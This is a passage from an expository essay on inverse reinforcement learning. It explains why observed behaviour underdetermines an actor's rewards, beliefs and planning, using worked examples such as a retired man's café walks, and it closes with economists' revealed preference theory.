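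The same can happen when the actor's patience changes. Suppose the retired man's discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.89. The fitted rewards predict that he will now walk on nearly every afternoon if h at the square is 500, and on 3% of afternoons if it is −500. Few observers would take an h of 500 seriously, though, because it gives the walk a reward of 449 and the café −498. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that an observer who knows which reward functions are likely may do much better. But that knowledge has to come from a source other than the behaviour.

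### Actors who never err and actors who change their plans

How much remains open also depends on how the actor decides, because mistakes can reveal preferences that flawless behaviour would hide. Suppose the man always took the best action and so went to the café every afternoon. The observer would learn that no other option is better, but not whether he would rather stay in or go to the shop. The softmax actor sometimes stays in and sometimes goes to the shop, so the observer can infer which he prefers from how often he does each.

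Skalse and Abate describe the ambiguity for perfect actors exactly. The observer can assign any values to the states, and any rewards that keep the same actions optimal will fit the behaviour. The observer can still find an optimal policy for the same world, but can't rank the other policies unless the world has only one state and two actions. If several actions are equally good but the actor uses only some of them, the observer may not be able to identify all the optimal policies.

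So far every actor has discounted rewards by the same factor at each step. Experiments suggest that *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward t steps away has the weight 1 / (1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, one step after another. With k at 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

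−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

After joining, the person faces −16 + 30/2 = −1, and would rather go home.

Their behaviour depends on how they deal with this reversal. A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person predicts that they would go home, so they never join. Someone seen walking past the gym may therefore think, at that moment, that joining and exercising would be worth it.

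For naive and sophisticated actors with softmax noise, the behaviour again leaves one number per state undetermined. The reward functions that fit have no simple formula, so the observer has to compute them backwards from the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate leave the exact ambiguity for resolute actors as an open problem, partly because what a resolute actor does in a given state can depend on how long ago they made the plan.

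This is a problem for a helper who wants to give people what they would choose if they were consistent. With k at 1, a reward one step away counts half as much as one now. Skalse and Abate prove that, for nearly any world and any constant discount factor other than 0.5, some reward functions fit the person's behaviour equally well but imply different policies for a consistent planner. This ambiguity remains even if the helper knows exactly how the person discounts.

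### Anchors and what they cost

An observer can recover a single reward function by adding information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Usually, the observer chooses one anchor action in each state and fixes its reward, as we did with staying in and the shop. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a constraint as picking one representative from the class of reward functions that fit. This representative is the actor's own reward function only if the anchored rewards are correct. If the man dislikes the shop, with a reward of −1, our anchor of 0 gave us the wrong sign for walking's reward.

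Rawat and Rust call the assumption about the anchor "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, even though its rewards and some of its predictions are wrong.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serial fiction and can stop after any episode. Lee and colleagues assume that someone who stops gets nothing more from the serial, so they give stopping a reward of 0 and nothing follows it. In a softmax model, this fixes the value of every state at which stopping is possible:

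V(s) = −ln π(stop | s).

The fewer readers stop at a given point, the more they must expect from reading on. Suppose 20% of readers stop before chapter 7 and 5% of the rest stop before chapter 8. With γ at 0.9, the chance to read chapter 8 is worth −ln 0.05 = 3.00. Reading chapter 7 has a Q of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so its own reward is 1.39 − 0.9 × 3.00 = −1.31. Most readers still read chapter 7 because they want to get to chapter 8. Lee and colleagues used their estimates to predict the effect of different prices, and found that free access to weaker episodes can increase later purchases by readers who are willing to pay a lot.

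In this model, zero means "as good as stopping and doing whatever the reader would do instead". A mediocre chapter may therefore count as desired for a bored reader on a long train journey but not for the same reader at home.

### Watching the actor in more than one situation

Instead of assuming a reward, an observer can look for a second situation in which the same rewards lead to different choices. Suppose the retired man has a brother with exactly the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, who sets out on 61.4% of afternoons. Let d be the reward for walking minus the reward for staying in. The two men's choices at home then give two equations:

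d + 0.9 × V(square) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386,

d + 0.5 × V(square) = ln(0.614 / 0.386) = 0.465.

Subtracting one from the other gives V(square) = 2.30, so d is −0.69. This rules out the reward functions in which h is 1 or 3, under which the brother would have walked on 70% or 84% of afternoons. Watching the man himself during the roadworks would answer the same question.

Cao and colleagues prove that if actors go on acting indefinitely, an observer can determine their rewards up to a constant from the policies of two actors who have the same rewards but different discount factors, or who act in environments where actions have different effects. The two situations must differ enough to separate immediate rewards from the value of what follows. Rawat and Rust add that watching experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors.

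The constant that remains unknown is the one needed to define "neutral". The observer now knows how much better each action is than every other, in any state, but not which of them the actor desires. Cao and colleagues say that nobody can determine this constant without observing the actor's reward or value directly in at least one state. In the café example, where an afternoon that has ended counts as 0, the brother's behaviour determines the rewards at the square but not how the man feels about staying in.

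The method also requires the rewards to be the same in both situations. Brothers who differ in patience may well differ in how they feel about walking, and roadworks may make the walk itself unpleasant. If the situations are too similar, a small error in estimating behaviour causes a large error in V(square). An observer who overestimates the man's walking by one percentage point will overestimate V(square) by 0.16 if the brother's discount factor is 0.5, but by 3.2 if it is 0.88.

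Games have the same ambiguity, since each player's behaviour fits more than one reward function. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the observer is also a player, and its moves create different environments for the player who responds. The observer needs to know only what matters strategically, not the exact rewards.

### Deadlines and connected states

Sometimes a single decision problem can give an observer the kind of information that a second environment would. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied actors with a fixed number of steps and rewards that don't change over time. Nothing follows the last step, so choices there depend only on immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on where each action leads. As the deadline approaches, the observer therefore sees choices based on the same rewards but different futures.

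When the outcome of every action is certain, this can determine the rewards up to a constant. It does so, for example, if the actor can stay in the starting state, can reach every other state from it, and has time for one more step than the longest of these routes takes. Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with uncertain outcomes, provided the actor has enough different actions in each state.

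The retired man's afternoons fail this test. He is always at home at the first step and at the square only at the second, so the observer never sees him in the same place with different amounts of time left. If he could wait at home for an hour and then decide again, a late walk would leave him no time to do anything at the square, so it would be as informative as a walk during the roadworks. However, the observer would have to assume that he enjoys a walk as much at five o'clock as at four.

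Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action, as AIRL does. Suppose two actions in the same state lead to states with different potentials. Shaping would then give the actions different rewards, which contradicts the assumption. Any two states that the actor can reach in one step from the same state must therefore have the same potential. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, the potential h is the same everywhere and the rewards are determined up to a constant. Kang states the general condition for this, which is that shaping with any non-constant potential must make the reward depend on the action.

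The argument fails if the actor always alternates between two groups of states. Someone who spends every night at home and every day elsewhere, for example, could have one potential at night and another during the day. Observed behaviour can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the state, though it cannot contradict an anchor. Cao and colleagues show that no state-only reward function exists for some policies. An observer who sees such a policy knows that the actor also cares about actions.

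### When the actor's picture of the world is unknown

In section 1, observers knew a medical AI's goal and knew that it was right about the patients it had seen, but they still could not predict its choices for new patients. Bellot and colleagues also work out how far such observations narrow the possibilities.

Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* between any two decisions as the difference in the average outcome that the AI expects from them in the new conditions. If the gap in favour of one decision is positive under every possible model, the observer can rule out the other. They call the AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

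The medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the new patients' second drug produces. A worked for all of these patients and B for half of them. Nobody has seen what either treatment does at that blood pressure for the other 60%. An AI could therefore expect A to work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. A's success rate minus B's may be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and B's minus A's as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since neither minimum is above 0, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

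More data of the same kind would not help, but a change to a level that was already common would. If 90% of patients had naturally been at that level, with the same success rates, A would work for at least 90% of patients and B for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A.

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions about the AI's knowledge and goals. The table shows the lowest possible gaps for the original 40%.

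| What the observer assumes about the AI | Lowest gap in favour of A | Lowest gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the observed effects exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs differ from the observed probabilities by at most 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded one is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a measure with no known relation to the recorded one | −1 | −1 |

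Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a gap of −1 means that the observer learns nothing from the data. The observer also learns nothing if the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but the observer doesn't know how. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range, as it does for rewards, and so does partial knowledge of which factors cause which.

Behaviour alone can't show whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair. Bellot and colleagues consider fairness in the sense that the AI would expect the same outcome for a patient if that patient had belonged to a different group. Whatever the AI has done, the difference it expects could be zero, so its behaviour can't show that it means to be unfair. The range of possible differences is also always as wide as the whole scale of outcomes, so its behaviour can't show that it sees its decisions as even close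 to fair.

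## What must the observer assume about how the actor decides?

So far, we have inferred what the retired man wants from his afternoons by assuming that he looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, knows where his walks lead and tends to pick the better option. His behaviour does not establish any of this. The observer has to assume something about how the man decides, because otherwise every possible reward function fits what he does. But a false assumption may lead the observer to conclude that the man likes something he dislikes, even though the inferred rewards fit his behaviour perfectly.

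### An observer who assumes nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an actor by a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is whatever turns the rewards into a policy, including the actor's biases and mistakes. (A behavioural model is the observer's assumption about the planner.) If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the observed policy, the pair fits the behaviour when

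p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows perfectly the actor's policy π, meaning what he would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help. They prove that any reward function can be paired with some planner, a rule for turning rewards into behaviour, that produces π. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. An actor with this planner acts from habit, and his preferences could be anything because they have no influence on what he does.

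In other pairs, the rewards do influence the behaviour. The table gives four descriptions of the retired man, and under each one he walks to the square on 80% of afternoons and chooses the café on 90% of his visits.

| How he decides | Staying in | Walking | Café | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and tends to pick better outcomes | 0 | −0.69 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Looks ahead and tends to pick worse outcomes | 0 | 0.69 | −2.20 | 0 |
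| Never looks ahead and tends to pick the better action | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Acts out of habit, whatever he wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The man in the second row seeks the lowest total reward he can get. His rewards are those of the first row with every sign reversed, so the two reversals cancel out and he does exactly what the first man does. Despite enjoying the walk, he sets out because it takes him to the café, which he hates.

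Watching the man's brother or waiting for roadworks ruled out some reward functions in the previous section, but neither can distinguish the men in the first two rows. With the square closed, both would set out on 33% of afternoons, and they would also agree in any other situation. Roadworks would expose the man who never looks ahead, because he would still set out on 80% of afternoons. They may not expose the creature of habit, who may have a different habit for days with roadworks. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this ambiguity, unlike the others, can survive any number of new environments.

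A cautious helper has no safe choice either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about a helper's loss, which is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause under any reward function. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the observer can't rule out the ones under which the helper's loss is large.

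### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. By this measure, the man who seeks misery is hardly more complex than the ordinary one, because describing him adds only two minus signs to the program.

The pair that treats the actor as a creature of habit is even simpler, and close to the shortest possible. A computer can produce the policy from any pair that fits by running the planner on the rewards, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The habit pair consists of that program and a reward of zero for everything, which adds almost nothing to the length.

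A believable description of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how the person errs. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is *anchoring*, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer needs such details to separate what someone thinks chocolate is worth from the effect of anchoring, and including them makes the program longer.

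Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a believable description. Their result also depends on the programming language. They consider only languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code, because someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character. Within those limits, the result still holds if the program's running time counts as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex does not solve the problem either, because an observer could explain the man's behaviour in some states by habit and in the rest by a failure to look ahead.

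The shortest program for the man's behaviour could well compute how much he likes the café and plan accordingly. Even if a preference for simplicity led the observer to that program, the observer would still have to decide which part of it to call the rewards. The habit pair can contain the same program, with all of it counted as the planner.

### Where the assumptions could come from

People judge every day what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The infants who expected a circle to take the direct route may already have had one. Armstrong and Mindermann hope researchers can find a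 small set of such assumptions and infer the rest from data.

Accepting this reply means accepting that an observer's conclusions about the actor depend partly on human judges, who don't always agree. In a 1984 study cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. An observer who copies human judgement therefore has to decide whose judgement to copy, and whether to copy it before or after they hear opposing arguments.

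Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) pioneered this approach, in which the observer learns the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps. It needs assumptions too, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have used. One is that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn from these how the actor plans. Suppose we somehow knew that the retired man's reward for walking was −0.69 and that the other rewards were as in the first row of the table. The frequency of his walks would then give us his discount factor:

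γ = (ln 4 + 0.69) / ln 10 = 0.9.

We could use this number to infer his rewards on other outings, but only if the known rewards come from a source other than his behaviour and he is equally patient on every outing.

The other assumption is that the actor is nearly rational. The observer begins with a softmax planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational actor. This steers the observer away from concluding that the actor seeks the worst, because a planner that does so is about as far from rational as possible. However, it assumes that people mostly do what is good for them by their own standards. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded from their experiments that learning the planner is significantly challenging in practice.

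The choice of planner has practical consequences when someone else has influenced the actor. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. If the buyers are rational in every situation, that conclusion is correct. If the adverts have overridden their judgement, the buyers may still have their old preferences and be acting against them. Both accounts fit the purchases. The second may be more dangerous to the buyers' freedom. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that serves an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

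### When the observer assumes wrongly

Most observers do assume a planner, usually some form of softmax choice. Suppose an observer has the right model of the retired man except that it puts his discount factor at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The reward for walking is then

ln 4 − 0.5 × ln 10 = 0.24,

where before it was −0.69. The observer now thinks that the man enjoys the walk. It has counted too little of the café's value towards his reasons for setting out, and makes up the difference with a liking for walking. The sign changes at a discount factor of about 0.60.

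The man's behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake until something changes, because a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 0.24 also imply that he walks on 80% of afternoons. During the roadworks, this observer would expect him to set out on 56% of afternoons, but he would do so on only 33%.

Other mistakes do less harm. A wrong noise scale, for example, only rescales the rewards and leaves the man's ranking of his options the same. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates under a strict test and a lenient one. An observer passes the strict test if the inferred rewards rank all policies in the same order as the actor's own rewards do, and the lenient test if the same policies are best under both.

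| What the observer assumes | Errors that pass the strict test | Errors that pass the lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| The actor always does what is best | None | None |
| Softmax choice, as in Bayesian IRL | A wrong noise scale | Any error about an actor who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise scale | A wrong noise scale, and others that have no simple description |

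Suppose a square has a café, a shop and a museum. A man goes to his favourite, the café, on 90% of visits and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. An observer who assumes softmax choice correctly infers that the café is his favourite. But because he goes to the shop and the museum equally often, the observer also concludes that he likes them equally, when he may much prefer the museum to the shop.

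The two softmax models look alike but are not interchangeable. An actor who follows the entropy model values having a choice, so he may often take an action that isn't the best by his rewards alone. Suppose he gets a reward of −0.3 for walking and 0 for everything else. Staying in is best by his rewards, but he goes out on 58% of afternoons because he has two options at the square. An observer who used Bayesian IRL would infer a reward of 0.32 for walking and conclude that he should go out.

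No standard behavioural model is guaranteed to tolerate even the smallest error in the discount factor or the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite order. They prove that with any such error, no limit below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions holds in all cases, and they consider 0.5 very large. The result applies to nearly any environment, and new behavioural models are likely to have the same weakness.

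Skalse and Abate also consider the small errors that are unavoidable when an observer estimates a policy from a limited record. Suppose a man values the café 0.01 more than the shop, and so chooses it on 50.25% of visits. An observer who estimates 49.75% will infer the opposite preference, and even 1,000 visits are too few to tell these percentages apart. Such reversals are provably possible under any continuous behavioural model. But the proof relies on actors who hardly care about anything, and Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer could reasonably exclude them.

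These theorems describe the worst case, and many errors are harmless in practice. With our anchors, a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the retired man's reward for walking only from −0.69 to −0.66. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. An observer who cannot get the model exactly right may therefore still gain from improving it.

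Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also studied how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward. They measured the effect by the straight-line distance between two lists of rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading. For the man who barely prefers the café, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but imply opposite preferences. Doubling all the rewards produces a distant list with the same ranking. They add that many of the results require a mathematical condition, strong log-concavity, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

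### Options the actor does not have

The observer also has to know what the actor could have done. Suppose there is a library on the square that admits only members, and the retired man isn't one. An observer who doesn't know the rule sees him pass the library on all 800 visits. A program that never lets an estimated probability fall below one in a thousand would give the library a reward of

ln(0.001 / 0.1) = −4.61,

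relative to the shop, which he enters on 10% of visits. The observer would conclude that he detests libraries, although he may have spent years on the waiting list.

The neighbour makes this mistake about the woman and the bakery if he forgets that she may have no money. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied such errors about an actor's options, and Skalse and Abate report that they can be catastrophic. An observer can also go wrong by leaving out an option the actor has. If the man stays in on wet afternoons because a friend drives over to play chess, an observer who doesn't know about the friend will think he likes being alone at home.

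These errors persist with more observation of the same kind, which makes the observer more certain that the man avoids the library. Knowing the membership rule would correct the mistake at once, but the rule is a fact about the library that the man's behaviour does not reveal.

### Actors who are misinformed or tempted

An observer who assumes softmax choice treats mistakes as random, so an actor who often makes the same mistake seems to want the result. Evans and colleagues built an observer that allows for two systematic causes of mistakes, false beliefs and temptation. They tested it on short stories about walkers looking for somewhere to eat, including the section 1 story about the long route to a vegetarian café.

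They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting. Let U(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s. If the action lies d steps in the future, its value to the actor, including what follows, is

EU(a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected EU(a′, d + 1),

where a′ is the next action and k sets how steeply the actor discounts. The naive actor from the previous section predicts a′ with the delay at d + 1, as the choice looks from now. The sophisticated actor predicts it with d set to 0, as the choice will look when the moment comes.

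Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is delicious now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −5 afterwards, for a total of 3, and a vegetarian lunch at a café is worth 2 and then 5, for a total of 7. Let k be 1, and suppose a walker will pass the doughnut shop in three steps and could reach the café in four.

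| | Doughnut | Vegetarian lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before the doughnut shop | 8/4 − 5/5 = 1.00 | 2/5 + 5/6 = 1.23 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 8 − 5/2 = 5.50 | 2/2 + 5/3 = 2.67 |

An actor sets out for lunch and ends up with a doughnut. An observer who assumes she makes only random mistakes would take the doughnut as evidence that she prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues allow for ignorance by modelling an actor who assigns probabilities to facts, such as whether a restaurant is open, and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing more. Their observer also uses Bayes' rule, jointly inferring the rewards, the actor's beliefs, how steeply the actor discounts the future, how noisy its choices are, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of temptation. This gives the observer a range of explanations, each with a probability.

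Suppose a walker heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, even though another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started. Unless her choices are partly random, her route is hard to explain if she had accurate beliefs and always wanted a doughnut from either branch, or if she wanted lunch and could easily resist doughnuts. An observer that knows her beliefs are accurate and the branches are identical concludes that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive, meaning that she didn't foresee the temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

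Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first test, 120 people read that the walker knew all the relevant facts, and saw two earlier trips on which she had gone to the vegetarian café. They rated temptation as a better explanation than others, such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks, both when she gave in to it and when she avoided it by taking the longer route.

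In the second test, people didn't see the earlier trips or know what the walker knew. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the trip that ended in the doughnut shop and 40 for the long route. Many suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or had set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The observer and the people agreed on the three leading explanations for each trip. Both also favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. The observer did so because temptation explains these trips only if the rewards lie in a narrow range.

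In the third test, a walker went to the doughnut shop twice and once took the long route to the vegetarian café. The observer that modelled temptation put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. An observer without a model of temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Of 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café.

That is a majority of 27 to 23, which could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that people in general would pick the café. It does show that many people don't simply count choices, because someone who did would have picked the doughnut shop. The walkers, like the figures in section 3, are drawings with no preferences, so agreement with human judges is the only standard here. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work.

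### How beliefs and desires trade off

Evans and colleagues' observer often can't decide between a false belief and an unusual desire. The retired man's afternoons show why. Suppose that he thinks the square may be closed when he gets there, in which case he would have to turn back and the afternoon would be over. Let c be the probability he gives to finding it open. His reward for walking is then

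r(walking) = ln 4 − γ × c × ln 10.

| Discount factor γ | His belief c that the square is open | Inferred reward for walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

All four rows fit his behaviour. The less likely he thinks he is to reach the café, the more he must like the walk to set out as often as he does. Pessimism has the same effect as impatience, because only the product of γ and c enters the formula. Someone who has made the trip 800 times will have a good idea of whether the square is open, but a newcomer to the town may not.

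The same action can even indicate opposite preferences, depending on what the actor believes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call is rational in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand.

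An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that even then, we rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

The number of unknowns grows quickly when the observer must also infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns that produce a policy, which are the discount factor, the rewards and the actor's beliefs about where each action leads. By their count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknowns, 300 of which are beliefs, while the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers.

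Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the actor's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate these probabilities from the record and treat the actor's beliefs as known. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. To test it, an observer needs a case where the rewards are known and only the beliefs are in doubt.

In professional tennis, it is reasonable to assume that the players want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024) examines whether top players serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 to winning the game and 0 to losing it. They used records of professional matches to estimate how often each kind of serve succeeds, then worked out what the server would have to believe about his serves for his choices to be optimal.

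A tennis server has to be unpredictable, but if he mixes his serves well, each direction should give him the same chance of winning. Otherwise he could gain by using the better direction more often. Anderson and colleagues found that most of the players they studied did not achieve this balance. Rafael Nadal, for example, won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, but could have won 91.5% with the best choice of directions, at least until Djokovic noticed and adapted. Anderson and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to mistaken beliefs about which serves work, rather than to an inability to act well on those beliefs.

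In this case, an observer who assumed rational expectations, taking the players' beliefs to be accurate, would have had to conclude wrongly from their serves that they cared about something besides winning. The opposite error is also possible. If a player avoids a certain serve because it hurts his shoulder, an observer who is sure that the player wants only to win will conclude that he mistakenly believes the serve doesn't work.

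### How far ahead the actor looks

Even when the rewards are known, what an observer infers about a tennis player's beliefs depends on how far ahead the observer assumes the player is thinking. Anderson and colleagues compared servers who plan for the whole game, for the current point or for a single serve. Andy Murray won 72% of his service games against Djokovic. If he was planning for the whole game, his choices make sense only if his beliefs were pessimistic enough to imply a winning rate of 58%. If he was planning for the current point, the beliefs that best explain his choices imply his actual rate of 72%.

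Anderson and colleagues fitted these models to ten pairings of server and receiver. The model in which the server plans to the end of the point performed best for four pairings, the single-serve model for three, and the whole-game model for one. For the other two, a flexible description of the serves that assumed no planning performed better than all three models.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the observer infer how far ahead a person is looking at each moment. Earlier research found that people plan less deeply under time pressure, for example, and may stop considering a course of action that begins with a large loss. Standard AIRL, the adversarial method from section 4, instead assumes that people always take the whole future into account.

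Kim and colleagues' program learns one reward function and several policies. The policy for depth h adds up the rewards of the next h steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after them. A further part of the program, the router, estimates how much weight each depth has in each state. The prediction for a person in state s is the weighted average

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s),

where the sum runs over the depths, πₕ is the policy for depth h and p(h | s) is its weight.

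They tested the program on two computer tasks. In one, 52 people steered a pedestrian across roads with a limit of 30 seconds, and the program could choose among depths of 2 to 10 steps. In the other, 47 people drove a car along a three-lane road and tried to overtake the others, with depths of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. On episodes that the program had not seen in training, its top guess was the person's actual action more often than that of standard AIRL:

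| | Standard AIRL | With foresight that varies by state |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing roads | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking | 62.9% | 71.8% |

A better account of foresight improved the predictions in these tasks, but the inferred rewards were still consistent with those from standard AIRL. In the café example, by contrast, a wrong assumption about patience led the observer to infer that the actor liked something they disliked.

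A mixture of several policies can fit behaviour more flexibly than a single one, so the better predictions alone don't prove that people looked ahead as far as the program inferred. But measures based on the inferred depths correlated with how anxious and impulsive people said they were, which suggests that the depths capture something real about them. The method also assumes that a person wants the same things at every depth. If a pedestrian stops caring about the score when a car comes close and only wants to get out of the way, the program can explain this only as a change in foresight.

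## Is there a fact about what the actor wants beyond what it does?

Two of the men in the previous section behave alike in every possible situation. One likes the café and plans well to get there, while the other hates it and plans just as well to make himself miserable. Most of us would say they are different people, because one enjoys his afternoons and the other suffers through them. But if an attitude is only a pattern in what someone does, these are two descriptions of one man, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, and an observer could use either description without missing anything.

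An inferred attitude can differ from a first-person attitude only if there is a fact about the actor that the observer can get wrong. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether there is such a fact, at least for the purposes of economics. Philosophers ask the same question about minds in general.

### Preference as a pattern of choices

Economists once explained what people buy by the *utility*, or satisfaction, they expect to get from it. Nobody could measure satisfaction, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to derive the theory of consumer demand without it, from conditions on observable choices. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, people's choices follow from their preferences in the older models, whereas *revealed preference theory* starts with the choices and uses a preference ordering only as a formal way to represent them.

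Economists call Samuelson's main condition the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she must never buy the other when she could have afforded the one. Let x₁ and x₂ be different baskets that she buys at prices p₁ and p₂. Then

if p₁ · x₁ ≥ p₁ · x₂, then p₂ · x₂ < p₂ · x₁,

where the dot means that each price multiplies the quantity of its good and the results are added. Suppose basket A holds six pastries and two coffees, and basket B holds two pastries and six coffees.

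| | Price of a pastry | Price of a coffee | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 2 | 1 | 14 | 10 | A |
| Second week, if pastries get dearer | 3 | 1 | 20 | 12 | B |
| Second week, if the prices swap | 1 | 2 | 10 | 14 | B |

In the first week she spends 14 on A when B would have cost her 10, so she reveals a preference for A. If pastries get more expensive and she spends 12 on B, she is still consistent, because 12 would not have bought A. If instead the prices swap and she pays 14 for B, she breaks the axiom, because she could have had A for 10.

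The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, so a shopper could obey it and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts how economists dealt with this. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added further conditions on choice and showed that together they have the same consequences for demand as assuming that shoppers have a preference ranking. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed.

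None of this settles whether the shopper has a preference in her mind. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that "revealed preference" can mean either that economists should use only people's choices as evidence or that preferences are nothing more than patterns in those choices. Someone can accept the restriction on evidence and still think that choices are evidence of something beyond the choices themselves. Archaeologists have little evidence except pots and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. The observer could therefore miss something about the shopper's preferences unless those preferences are nothing more than patterns in her choices.

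### Rules and beliefs behind a choice

Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people often choose as a rule or convention requires, whatever they would prefer. His main case was the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the police question two friends separately. If both keep quiet, each gets a year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did. But both grew up with the rule that you never inform on a friend, so both keep quiet. An observer who equates preference with choice will conclude that each man prefers to keep quiet. In Sen's view, they only act as if they had that preference, and as a result each serves one year instead of the five he would have served if both had acted on their real preferences.

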